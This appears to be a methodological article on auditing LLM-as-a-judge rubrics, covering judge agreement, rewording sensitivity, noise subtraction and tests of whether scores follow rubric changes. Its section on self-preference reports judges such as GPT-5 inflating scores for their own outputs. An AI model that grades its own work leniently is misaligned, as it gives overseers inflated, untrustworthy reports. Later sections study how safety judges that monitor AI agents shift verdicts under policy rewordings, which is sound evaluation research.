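In the main experiment, these three judges scored responses from 32 models to 100 writing tasks at 11 temperature settings. Two judges' rankings of the models correlated at about 0.99, but their scores for individual responses correlated at only 0.72. The ICC, which also drops when some judges are stricter than others, was 0.67.

Part of this gap arises because averaging over 100 tasks cancels many errors, and because the models' average scores ranged from 1.2 to 7.8, which made them easy to rank. The gap therefore doesn't prove that the judges were superficial, but it shows that agreement about which model is better is weak evidence of agreement on a single response.

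Song and colleagues also tested how much agreement comes from sharing a rubric. When each judge wrote its own rubric, the judges' scores correlated at about 0.24. When the judges shared five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but wrote their own criteria under them, the correlation rose to about 0.62. Song and colleagues conclude that rubric structure accounts for 62% of the agreement, since (0.62 − 0.24) / 0.62 is about 0.62.

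Treating agreement between judges that share a rubric as artificial goes too far. Judges with different rubrics measure different things, and a rubric is supposed to make raters look at the same qualities. The result is still a useful warning that judges can agree because a rubric has narrowed their attention, even to the wrong things.

Agreement also fell when the judges wrote down knowledge before scoring, from 0.64 to 0.43 on one model's responses and from 0.67 to 0.53 on another's. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that the earlier agreement was shallow. But they had no human ratings, so the new scores could be noisier instead. They argue that noise would have reduced agreement everywhere, but it rose for education and academic writing. Those increases are hard to reconcile with the overall drop, so it remains unclear which explanation is right.

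### Judges that score their own responses

Judges may also make different errors on their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this with 12 judges that scored one another's responses and their own. They looked only at criteria that a response had failed, and calculated

self-preference ratio = (share of its own failures that a judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

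If a judge wrongly passes 6% of its own failed outputs and 4% of other models', the ratio is 1.5. Comparing the two rates avoids mistaking a judge that is equally lenient with all outputs for one that favors its own.

The first tests used criteria that a program can check, so the right verdicts were known. On IFEval, which has instructions such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly distinguishable from chance. The effect was much stronger on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. GPT-5 was right on 97% of verdicts there but was 20 times as likely to pass a failure in its own code as one in an unrelated model's. A judge can be very accurate overall and still inflate its own score.

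The cause may be favoritism, or the model may misunderstand a problem in the same way when it writes the code and when it judges it. The ratio doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but the score is too high in either case.

On HealthBench, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 overestimated its own score by about 4 points compared with a panel of judges. Self-preference affected criteria with negative weights more than those with positive weights, and criteria about communication or emergency referrals more than those about accuracy. However, five of the 12 judges had ratios below 1, meaning they graded their own responses more strictly. The correct verdicts were also less certain here, because Pombal and colleagues determined them by the majority vote of five judges.

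Mukherjee and colleagues found no self-preference in the two model families they could check, so the bias probably depends on the model and the task. The simplest precaution is to keep judges from scoring their own developer's models. If that is impractical, a panel of judges from different families helps. In the IFEval test, a vote among five such judges reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Dropping criteria on which judges often disagreed also reduced the bias, so low agreement can help an auditor find biased criteria.

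### Six ways to produce a rubric

Roy and colleagues' audit of six methods allows a test of whether the rubrics with the highest agreement also do well on other measures, as they should if agreement were a good guide to overall quality. All six methods produce general rubrics for use on many prompts. AgentEval works from descriptions of the task, while the other five, including the researchers' own PReMISE, learn from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other.

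The pairs came from four datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer3 and Arena-Expert-5K. For each dataset, the researchers used 1,000 pairs to produce the rubrics and up to 500 to audit them. They used another 3,000 to measure how often a judge with the rubric chose the response that people had preferred.

In the table, "text checks" is how many of the five well-formedness checks a criterion passed on average. Alpha measures agreement among three automated judges that scored each criterion from 0 to 10. "Flips" is the share of pairs on which at least one of five runs differed from the majority. "Paraphrase" is the correlation between results under different wordings of a criterion.

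| Method | Text checks | Alpha | Flips | Paraphrase | Matches human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 3.4 | 0.58 | 28.1% | 0.70 | 68.2% |
| Inverse CAI | 3.4 | 0.56 | 37.8% | 0.54 | 67.5% |
| PReMISE | 4.2 | 0.53 | 26.3% | 0.60 | 65.0% |
| AutoRule | 2.1 | 0.51 | 25.9% | 0.59 | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 4.4 | 0.36 | 34.6% | 0.59 | 68.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.9 | 0.32 | 13.9% | 0.37 | 68.7% |

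AgentEval had the highest agreement among judges, while Auto-Rubric had the lowest but best matched human preferences. The differences in the last column are small, though, with five of the methods within 1.2 points of one another, so it is safer to conclude that agreement did not predict accuracy than that low agreement improves it.

Auto-Rubric also had the fewest flips, so a judge can be consistent with itself while different judges disagree. This may be because Auto-Rubric's criteria are very narrow. On UltraFeedback, only 3% of them applied to a typical prompt, compared with 82% of AgentEval's. Each judge may have scored the criteria that didn't apply in a consistent way that differed from the other judges'.

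As with human raters, agreement depended on the responses. AgentEval's alpha was 0.81 on HH-RLHF but 0.26 on Arena-Expert-5K. Auto-Rubric has no agreement figure for HelpSteer3, so its average excludes that dataset, but its alpha was the lowest of the six on each of the other three.

Roy and colleagues then tried two repairs on PReMISE's rubrics. The first kept only criteria that usually gave a higher score to the response people preferred. This raised the match with human preferences from 65.0% to 68.6%, but alpha fell from 0.53 to 0.50. A team that accepted only changes that raised alpha would have rejected this improvement. The second repair made the criteria harder to exploit and barely changed alpha, which fell from 0.531 to 0.519.

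### When agreement is still necessary

If each reply has one correct verdict, then whenever two judges disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Two judges who disagree on 20% of replies therefore have an average error rate of at least 10%. The error rate may be lower if some replies have two reasonable verdicts, but an auditor still can't treat either judge's verdict as final.

Agreement between judges also limits how accurate their numerical scores can be. If two equally good judges have unrelated errors and their scores correlate at r, each judge's scores correlate with true quality at √r. For the judges who rated linguistic acceptability, r was 0.356, so the estimated correlation with true quality is about 0.60. If the judges shared any errors, the actual correlation would be lower.

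How much this matters depends on how people use the scores. If the shop uses one judge to decide whether to send each reply, a 20% disagreement rate means the choice of judge determines what happens to one reply in five. If the shop compares two chatbots over 1,000 replies, many of the errors will cancel out, as long as they don't favor one chatbot.

The same reasoning may explain how Auto-Rubric matched human preferences despite its low agreement. A judge's choice between two responses can draw on 20 criteria, so errors on some of them may not change the result. Having many criteria would not help a team that needs to know whether a reply met a specific one, or that uses one criterion as a gate for others.

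## Testing whether rewording changes the scores

Two people can write the same criterion in different words. If a judge gives different verdicts on the two versions, some of its scores depend on who happened to write the rubric. An auditor can measure this in five steps:

1. Choose which surface features to vary.
2. Write the variants, changing one feature at a time.
3. Check that each variant asks for the same thing as the original.
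4. Score the same responses at least twice with every version, keeping the judge and its settings fixed.
5. Compare the flips between versions with the flips between repeat runs of one version.

### What to vary

The repaired headphones rubric gives an example of each kind of rewording.

| Feature | Original | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | The reply tells the customer how to get a return label. | The reply tells the buyer how to get a return label. |
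| Sentence order | The reply is polite. It fails if it blames, mocks or lectures the customer. | A reply fails if it blames, mocks or lectures the customer. It must be polite. |
| Criterion order | The return-label criterion comes last. | The return-label criterion comes first. |
| Score labels | "Met" or "not met" | "Yes" or "no" |
| Layout | Numbered list | Table |
| Surrounding instruction | "Decide whether the reply meets this criterion." | "Does the reply meet this criterion?" |

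Criterion order matters only if the judge sees several criteria at once. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested 60 combinations of a judge and a criterion, and in 58 of them the criterion's score depended on its place in the list. The largest shift in a criterion's average score was 0.80 points. Scoring each criterion in a separate call avoids this problem.

A different test rewords the response instead of the rubric. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) checks whether a judge gives a response the same score after a paraphrase or a change of layout. An auditor should report those results separately, since they show how a response's style affects the judge's scores.

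### Checking that a variant is equivalent

Changing "tells the customer how to get a return label" to "explains to the customer how to get a return label" could change which replies pass. The reply "Labels are under My Orders" tells the customer how to get one, but a strict rater might say it explains nothing. A good check is to ask two people who know the shop's policy to invent a reply that would pass one version and fail the other. If they find one, the two versions aren't equivalent.

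*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) used five wordings of each judge prompt. Annotators gave pairs of wordings an average of 76 out of 100 for how closely they described the same task. In one wording the question is "Is the response understandable?", and in another it is whether the response is "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense response can be understandable without being easy to comprehend, so a careful judge could reasonably pass it under the first wording only.

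Software that compares the meanings of sentences would probably not detect which rewordings change the verdicts. It rated the wordings 0.93 out of 1 for similarity on average, and wordings it rated as more similar did not produce more similar verdicts (correlation −0.11).

Subasic and colleagues measured agreement at a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 when five models repeated identical prompts. Across different wordings, the average fell to 0.40, though their paper also gives a figure of 0.24. Pairs of wordings that differ slightly in meaning, like the one above, probably explain part of the drop. But human annotators who followed the same reworded instructions reached 0.80, so the wordings can't have differed much in meaning for them.

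### Subtracting run-to-run noise

Suppose a judge scores 400 responses twice with the same prompt and contradicts itself on 24 of them. Its run-to-run noise is 24/400, or 6%. When the auditor rewords the prompt, the judge's verdict differs from its original one on 40 responses, or 10%. The excess flip rate is the difference:

excess flip rate = flip rate under the rewording − run-to-run noise = 10% − 6% = 4 percentage points

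It would be wrong to report 10 points as the effect of the wording, because the judge would have changed its verdict on about 6% of responses even without the rewording. The 10% is still worth reporting because, if the shop plans to score each reply once, it better indicates how often a colleague using a different wording would get a different verdict.

Even with 400 responses, the 4-point difference is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval is about 2 to 6 points if every response that flipped on the repeat also flipped on the rewording, and about 0 to 8 points if none did.

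The auditor should run both the original and the reworded rubric more than once, because one may give noisier scores than the other. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reversed the numbers on rating scales, so that 1 rather than 5 meant "excellent", and converted the scores back before comparing them. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4o mini repeated its own scores 90.2% of the time with the normal scale and 86.6% with the reversed one. Agreement between the two scales was 65.0%, which is 25.2 points below the repeat rate for the normal scale and 23.4 points below the average of the two repeat rates.

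### Why a noisy judge can look stable

A judge that already flips often has less agreement left to lose. To see how this affects the subtraction, let p be the chance that a judge passes a particular response under the original wording, and q the chance under the new one. If the runs are independent, two runs of the original wording differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the new one with probability 2q(1 − q). One run of each differs with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two repeat rates leaves

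excess flip rate = (p − q)²

The excess flip rate squares the change in a judge's chance of passing a response, so small shifts barely affect it. Suppose a rewording raises a noisy judge's chance of passing each response from 40% to 60%. The overall pass rate rises by 20 points, but the excess flip rate is only 0.2², or 4 points. If a judge with no noise changed its verdict from "not met" to "met" on 20% of responses, the pass rate would also rise by 20 points, but the excess flip rate would be 20 points.

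*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gives an extreme example from judges rating the coherence of summaries. Llama 3.1 8B never changed its score on a repeat run but changed it on 33.2% of summaries after a rewording, an excess of 33.2 points. A DeepSeek V4 Flash model changed its score on 37.0% of repeats and 37.2% of rewordings, an excess of 0.2 points. Subtracting the repeat rate makes the DeepSeek model look almost perfectly stable, although its scores changed more often than Llama's.

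The same problem affects comparisons between judges. On Kim and colleagues' news summaries, reversing the scale changed 19.2% of Gemma-4-31B's scores and 18.1% of GPT-5.4's. But GPT-5.4 also changed 13.8% of its scores when the same prompt was repeated. Subtracting this noise for each judge leaves 16.9 points for Gemma and only about 4 for GPT-5.4. Kim and colleagues conclude that raw agreement makes Gemma look too good. That is fair, but GPT-5.4's noise may be hiding some of its sensitivity to the scale. The subtraction is more useful for choosing a remedy. Averaging several runs of one prompt would steady GPT-5.4's scores but do little for Gemma's, which would still depend on the scale's direction.

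An auditor with a noisy judge should first reduce the noise, for example by lowering the temperature. In Subasic and colleagues' test of identical prompts, raising the temperature from almost 0 to 0.7 lowered kappa from 0.89 to 0.39. If noise remains, the auditor can run each wording many times and compare pass rates, and should treat an excess near zero as inconclusive.

### What to report for scales

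A flip rate alone leaves out too much when scores run from 1 to 5. In this example, a judge gives four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and two rewordings each change every score.

| | Scores | Exact match | Mean shift | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rewording | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0% | +1 | 1.0 |
| Second rewording | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 0% | 0 | 0.6 |

The first rewording makes the judge more lenient but keeps the replies in the same order. It would affect a shop that sends every reply scoring at least 4, but not one that only picks the best reply. The second keeps the average the same but changes the order of the replies. The auditor should report all three statistics and also calculate them for repeat runs, since noise also lowers exact match and rank correlation.

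### Twenty-five judges on four tasks

*JudgeSense* is a benchmark of 880 items from existing datasets with human labels. Each task has five instructions that differ only in wording, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The judge receives each item with two of these instructions, twice with each.

Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 25 judges from eight developers. They excluded a judge's result on a task if the judge gave the same answer on fewer than 90% of repeats, which removed 11 of 98 results.

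| Task | Items | Judge's question | Judges counted | Average excess flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 250 | How coherent is this news summary, from 1 to 5? | 19 | 18.1 points |
| Factuality | 250 | Is this statement correct? | 24 | 5.7 points |
| Preference | 130 | Which of two chatbot responses is better? | 20 | 4.5 points |
| Relevance | 250 | Which of two passages is more relevant to a query about COVID-19? | 24 | 3.4 points |

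The 90% rule came from a pilot in which a wrong setting lowered repeat agreement to 86.4% and hid the whole effect. The rule can bias the excess flip rate, because repeat agreement is part of that rate's calculation. Without the rule, the rate falls to 15.8 points for coherence and rises to 3.9 for relevance, so the main pattern remains.

The researchers treated effects under 2 points as too small to matter, a threshold they set after seeing the first judge's results. Seven of the judges came from one developer, Alibaba, so the researchers also adjusted for the similarity of related models. After that adjustment, they could show that the effect exceeded 2 points only for coherence and factuality. Many individual results were also too imprecise to interpret alone. In 36 of the 87 results they counted, the test could not reliably have detected an effect as small as the one it measured.

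Most of the gap between coherence and the other tasks comes from the five-point scale. When the researchers grouped scores of 4 and 5 as "high" and the rest as "low", the excess for coherence fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. This was still the largest excess of the four tasks, but only about 1.3 times that for factuality. A yes-or-no question may miss small changes in judgment that a five-point scale would record.

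The excess flip rate also depended on the judge. On coherence, it ranged from 6.2 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 33.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. Size did not predict stability within the Qwen3 family. The models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters had excess flip rates of 3.2, 0.4 and 3.6 points on relevance, and 6.0, 4.2 and 4.4 on factuality.

These figures have limits for anyone auditing a rubric. The judges followed one- or two-sentence instructions, not rubrics with several criteria, and none came from OpenAI. Nobody independently checked that the 40 pairs of instructions were equivalent, although a program confirmed that both instructions in each pair asked for the same answers in the same direction.

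### The same judge inside an agent harness

Many teams run judges through an agent harness, a program that manages a model's prompts and tools. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 both directly and through a harness that sent items in batches of 50 and did not let them set the temperature.

| Task | Noise, direct | Noise, harness | Excess, direct | Excess, harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
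| Factuality | 0.0% | 9.0% | 4.4 points | 1.0 point |
| Coherence | 0.2% | 31.6% | 20.6 points | 12.4 points |
| Relevance | 1.0% | 17.1% | 5.8 points | 2.9 points |
| Preference | 3.5% | 11.9% | 8.1 points | 1.2 points |

The harness made Haiku much noisier, so its excess flip rate shrank on every task. Under the researchers' 90% rule, only the factuality result would count. This result covers only one judge in one harness, but it is reason enough for an auditor to test a judge in the software that will run it in practice.

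### Mistakes to avoid

The researchers withdrew an earlier version of *JudgeSense* after reviewers found serious faults. They describe these openly, along with new ones that they made and caught while rebuilding it. An auditor can learn several things from them:

- Use real items and record their sources. The first version had 75 items written directly into its code, but the paper described them as coming from existing benchmarks.
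- Vary the position of the correct answer. The first version always put it first, so a judge that answered "A" every time looked both accurate and perfectly stable.
- Keep every question in the same direction. One instruction asked whether a response contained errors, so "no" meant that it was accurate, while the others used "yes" for that. A judge that answered both correctly counted as contradicting itself. The apparent flip rate was almost the same for every judge, which pointed to a fault in the test.
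- Don't generalize from one developer's models. Three judges from Anthropic led the researchers to claim that the task matters more than the judge, and they retracted this after testing 25.
- Check whether the wording gives away the answer. While rebuilding the benchmark, the researchers assigned instructions in a fixed rotation that happened to line up with the correct and incorrect statements, so the pair of instructions revealed the label.

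To find such faults, Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend testing simple rules that involve no judgment, such as always choosing the longer response. If one of these rules does well, the test needs fixing.

### Rubric order, score labels and reference answers

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Li, Dou and colleagues changed the rubric itself. Their original prompt described the scores in order from 1 to 5. They reversed or shuffled these descriptions, replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals, or added a reference answer marked as worth 5 points. The table shows how often each judge's score changed on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 responses with a separate rubric for each task.

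| Judge | Order 5 to 1 | Shuffled | Letters | Roman numerals | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% | 37.6% |
| Mistral Small | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% | 36.5% |

Reversing the order changed almost a quarter of GPT-4o's scores, mostly by small amounts. The average change was 0.29 points across all scores, or about 1.2 points among those that changed. The rank correlation with human scores rose only from 0.57 to 0.58, so a team that checked just the correlation would have missed these changes.

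The judges ran at temperature 0, but Li and colleagues did not subtract run-to-run noise, so the table probably overstates the effect of the changes. They conclude that larger models are more stable, partly because reversing the order changed 46.2% of Qwen3-8B's scores and only 28.6% of Qwen3-32B's. The coherence results in *JudgeSense* suggest that larger models may simply be less noisy. Rewording changed 44.0% of the smaller model's scores and 29.6% of the larger one's, a similar gap, but on identical prompts the smaller model changed 27.2% of its scores and the larger one only 2.4%. The gap under rewording therefore doesn't show that the larger model was less sensitive to wording.

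Including a reference answer changed the most scores for four of the five judges, but this isn't an equivalent rewording because it gives the judge new information. It also generally improved agreement with human scores. Reference answers marked as worth 1 to 4 points were riskier because several judges tended to give other responses scores close to the reference answer's. A team that uses a single reference answer should therefore choose one that deserves full marks.

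Li and colleagues also suggest unconventional formats, such as letters or a descending order, to improve accuracy, but the evidence is weak. On BiGGen Bench, letters raised DeepSeek-V3's correlation with human scores by 0.007 and lowered GPT-4o's by 0.004.

Using both versions is a safer remedy. When Kim and colleagues reversed the scale, they found an excess above 2 points in 30 of 35 judge-benchmark combinations. Averaging the normal and reversed scores improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, by 0.003 to 0.040. This requires twice as many runs, and averaging any two runs removes some noise, so a team should check that it also improves agreement more than averaging two runs of the normal version.

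### Locking the rubric

In *RULERS*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) try to remove the effect of wording by fixing the rubric in advance. A model converts the rubric into a checklist that stays the same for every response. The judge scores each item 0, 1 or 2 and supports its scores with quotations from the text. A final step adjusts the scores to match how people use the scale.

In January 2026, *RULERS* tested its method with GPT-4o mini on student essays and summaries, using the original rubric, a version in reverse order and a paraphrase. Agreement with human scores changed little under this method, but it fell sharply for two simpler methods when the order was reversed, especially on one set of essays.

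This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that individual scores stayed the same. Many scores can change while agreement with people holds steady, as with GPT-4o's reversed rubric. The paraphrase may also have changed the rubric's meaning. In the researchers' example, "completely logical" becomes "flawless reasoning", which could be a higher standard, and "the explanation" becomes "the writing", which could cover more of the text.

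Locking also contributed less to accuracy than the final adjustment did. On the same essays, removing locking lowered agreement with people from 0.73 to 0.70, while removing the adjustment lowered it to 0.26. Locking keeps anyone from changing the checklist's wording by accident, but a differently worded checklist written from the same rubric might give different scores.

### Is the problem just crude answer matching?

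Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much reported prompt sensitivity comes from poor scoring methods. They gave seven models questions in 12 formats. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, the standard scoring method compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the answer options. With this method, the accuracy of one model, Gemma-2, ranged from 25% to 90% across the formats, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a language model instead read the answers and compared them with the correct ones, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The rankings of four models also became more consistent across formats, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

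Hua and colleagues provide good evidence about models that answer questions. But they reworded the questions, not the judge's instructions, so they did not test whether the judge was sensitive to wording. Their judge also had an easy task, since it received the correct answer. As Bellibatlu and colleagues reply, using a judge to reduce the effect of question wording on models' scores makes it more important to measure the judge's own sensitivity to wording.

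The objection does apply to some results for judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an excess of 15.8 points on relevance in *JudgeSense*, but it refused 24.7% of the requests, perhaps because they were medical. Of the remaining outputs, the program could not read 32.7% under one wording and 12.2% under the other. Much of the apparent sensitivity therefore came from differences in format. An auditor should count refusals and unreadable outputs separately for each wording before interpreting any flips.

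### Should a new wording give the same scores?

Although a reworded rubric is a new instrument, it should give the same scores as the original if both are meant to measure the same thing, just as two Celsius thermometers should give the same reading.

A rewording test applies only if the team would defend both versions as the same standard. Changing "customer" to "buyer" or a numbered list to a table should not change the verdict on any reply, so the excess flips are errors. Splitting a compound criterion, adding a reference answer or replacing two levels with five may change the standard itself. For example, scores fell when Dixit and Hosseini split criteria in HealthBench Professional, but that alone did not show that the judge was unstable. Such changes need a different test, of whether the new scores are better.

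Perfect stability is unrealistic to expect even when a rewording preserves the meaning, because people are sensitive to wording too. Subasic and colleagues cite a study in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement among human annotators from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators said both versions described the same task.

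## Testing whether scores follow a change of meaning

A rewording test like the one Bellibatlu and colleagues ran can't detect a judge that ignores the rubric. The auditor should therefore also test edits that change the meaning, and write down beforehand which verdicts ought to change and in which direction.

Suppose the headphones shop changes "The reply states the 30-day limit" to "The reply states the 14-day limit". Of 100 replies, 60 give the limit as 30 days, 10 give it as 14 by mistake, and 30 don't mention it. The 60 should now fail, the 10 should now pass, and the 30 should fail under both versions. If the judge changes 63 of the 70 verdicts that should change and 3 of the 30 that shouldn't, the auditor reports flip rates of 90% and 10%. The overall flip rate of 66% is much less informative, because a judge that flipped verdicts at random could also change 66 of them, about 46 of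 the 70 and 20 of the 30.

### Four possible results

Here are invented results for four judges.

| Judge | Excess flips after rewording | Correct changes after a change of meaning | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 90% | It follows the rubric |
| B | 1% | 5% | It mostly ignores the rubric |
| C | 25% | 90% | It follows the meaning but also reacts to the wording |
| D | 25% | 30% | It reacts to the wording and often misses the meaning |

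A rewording test doesn't distinguish A from B, and a test of meaning doesn't distinguish A from C. The distinction matters when choosing a repair, because averaging over several wordings might rescue C but would only make B's useless verdicts look more reliable.

Combining the stability and responsiveness results into one number can make very different judges look the same. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that never changes its verdict, which scores 100% for stability and 0% for responsiveness. A judge that changes its verdict after any edit scores the reverse. Both average 50%, and neither is useful. The paper credits the pairing of the two tests to earlier work by Ribeiro and colleagues on testing language models.

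### Choosing edits with a known effect

An auditor can edit either the rubric or the response. Editing the rubric shows whether the judge uses it at all. *LPG* (2026) tested guardrail models, which check content against a list of rules, by deleting only the rule that an unsafe case had broken, so that the right verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict correctly in 64% of cases and its reasoning version in 82%, but DynaGuard-8B, a model specialized for this job, did so in only 36%. With the whole list deleted, the models mostly answered "safe", so some of the correct changes might be reactions to a shorter list. To check, an auditor could delete a rule that the case did not break, which should leave the verdict at "unsafe".

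*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) shows a model the same image under two policies that call for different verdicts, and gives credit only if both verdicts are right. Scoring by pairs is sensible because a model that always answers "safe" gets half of the individual verdicts right but none of the pairs.

Reversing a rating scale, as Kim and colleagues did, combines both kinds of test, because the number should change while the judgment behind it stays the same. On a five-point scale, the reversal exposes a judge that always answers 4, since its answer on the reversed scale converts to 6 − 4 = 2, which doesn't match its original 4. It would miss a judge that always answers 3, because 3 converts to 3.

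Editing the response shows whether the judge's score depends on the rubric's criteria. *Judge Reliability Harness* includes a test that rewrites a response to clearly violate the rubric while keeping its topic and structure.

People should confirm the predicted effect of each edit, because a model that writes edits can mispredict their effects. Chen and colleagues tested whether judges notice when a scientific claim goes further than its evidence, for example when "in this basin" becomes "in all basins". Three people labeled 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited. Their majority label confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to overstate a claim, but only 96 of the 190 meant to be neutral entered the test. One problem was that the model had padded sentences with phrases like "as is well known", which look like filler but add a claim.

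Seven judges then graded the sentences, and the researchers set each judge's cut-off so that at least 90% of its verdicts stayed the same under neutral edits. On average, verdicts stayed the same for 94.5% of neutral edits, but the judges detected only 31.9% of the overstatements. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56.1%, and Llama 4 Scout detected 9.3%. On average, the judges detected 38.3% of the edits that made a claim cover more situations and 26.2% of those that made it sound more certain. The overstatements were deliberately small, and a looser cut-off would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms. A change from 30 days to 14 should be much easier to detect.

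### Strict and lenient safety policies

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, ran both halves of the test by editing the rubric. Their judges read a safety policy and a record of what an AI agent did, then answer "safe" or "unsafe". The policy, which serves as the rubric, has six rules on matters such as fraud, illegal activity and the sharing of user data. The researchers rewrote it in several ways, which the table illustrates with the clause "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization."

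| Edit | Example | Should verdicts change? |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | Puts the clause in the passive | No |
| Synonyms | "Is prohibited from" replaces "must not" | No |
| Moved exception | First says when sharing is acceptable, then forbids it otherwise | No |
| Weaker wording | "Should avoid" replaces "must not" | Possibly |
| Safe-first framing | Describes proper conduct before violations | Possibly |
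| Strict to lenient | Covers the same risks but sets a higher bar for "unsafe" | Yes, from "unsafe" to "safe" |

Three annotators checked the first three kinds of edit. They compared each rewrite with the original on six points:

- how binding the wording is ("must" or "should")
- which behaviors it covers
- which exceptions apply
- who has to justify an action
- which verdict applies in case of doubt
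- how serious an action must be to count as unsafe

A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three annotators found all six points unchanged. On the first attempt, 97% passed, and the researchers regenerated the rest until they passed. The annotators also found that 30% of the "weaker wording" and "safe-first" edits had changed nothing, so those two types of edit are weak tests of whether scores follow a change of meaning.

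Even this careful check may have missed some differences in meaning. The paper's full example of a synonym edit changes "verified authorization" to "confirmed consent". If a manager authorizes an agent to share an employee's address and the employee has not agreed, the agent has authorization but arguably not consent.

The records came from two collections with human labels, 300 from ASSEBench and 200 from R-Judge. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the larger GPT-5.6-sol judged 200 each. Gemini 3 Flash judged 300, but only 245 were usable because it often returned unreadable output. Every judge scored each of its records three times with the original policy to measure noise. The test of switching from the strict to the lenient policy used 200 ASSEBench records per judge.

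| Judge | Noise | Excess flips, equivalent edits | Excess flips, moved exceptions only | Flips, strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

When the policy changed from strict to lenient, 516 verdicts flipped, 515 of them from "unsafe" to "safe", so these judges respond to the policy.

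Weng and colleagues conclude that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength", but the table doesn't support this. Switching policies flipped between 32% and 71% of verdicts, while equivalent edits raised the flip rate at most 7.6 points above noise. The table supports the claim better for small changes of meaning. With Claude Haiku, replacing "must not" with "should avoid" produced 4.9 points of excess flips, fewer than the 6.4 points from moving an exception.

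The paper identifies moved exceptions as the worst of the equivalent edits, with an excess of up to 9.1 points. They were the worst for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, but changes in sentence structure affected Gemini more (10.4 points). Moving an exception may also change the emphasis. A policy that opens by saying when sharing is acceptable could make a reader think first about permission. A judge that applies the whole policy should still reach the same verdict, but this edit is less obviously neutral than a change from active to passive.

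The researchers also added irrelevant details to the policy, such as a version number and a review date. This flipped between 2.5% and 10.5% of the four smaller judges' verdicts. Those figures include noise, which could account for all of DeepSeek's 5.0%. But 35 of the 43 flips went from "safe" to "unsafe", so the official-looking details may have made the policy seem stricter.

### Clear and ambiguous cases

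A flip is more worrying on a clear case than on an ambiguous one. ASSEBench has two human labels for each record, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient one. Weng and colleagues call a case clear if the two labels match and ambiguous if they differ. (This differs slightly from rating indeterminacy, in which a single standard allows two verdicts.) They call a flip unreasonable if it occurs on a clear case after an equivalent edit. Unreasonable flips made up 18% to 43% of a judge's flips, depending on the judge. Without the moved exceptions, the range was 15% to 34% for the four smaller judges.

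In one such case, an agent republished copyrighted public-health material. Both human labels were "safe", and DeepSeek also answered "safe" on all three runs with the original policy. When the researchers moved the exception, DeepSeek answered "unsafe" and cited the rule about sharing private information.

Cases labelled clear had the same human verdict under both standards, so a judge's verdict on them arguably should not change when the policy switches from strict to lenient. Yet the four smaller judges flipped on 30% to 68% of clear cases, not much less than on ambiguous ones (34% to 78%). Either the judges changed their verdicts too readily, or the researchers' two policies were further apart than ASSEBench's two standards. The second explanation is plausible, because under the strict policy the judge must answer "unsafe" when in doubt, and under the lenient one it must lean toward "safe".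 A judge could change its verdicts in the right direction by following that instruction alone, without responding to any change in the six rules.

An auditor can avoid this uncertainty by changing one rule at a time and predicting the verdict for each case, as with the 14-day limit.

### A composite score and what it hides

Weng and colleagues combine their results into a Policy Invariance Score:

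score = 1 − 5 × (0.4E + 0.3(1 − D) + 0.3U)

E is the excess flip rate after equivalent edits, with negative values counted as zero. D is the share of strict-to-lenient flips that went in the expected direction, and U is the share of unreasonable flips. If the result is negative, the score is zero.

For GPT-5.6-sol, E is 0, D is 1 and U is 0.31, so the score is 1 − 5 × 0.3 × 0.31 = 0.535, which the paper rounds to 0.54. The paper labels this score "fragile" even though the judge had no excess flips and every strict-to-lenient flip went in the right direction. The whole deduction comes from U. For DeepSeek, which scored 0.28, U accounts for about 90% of the deduction.

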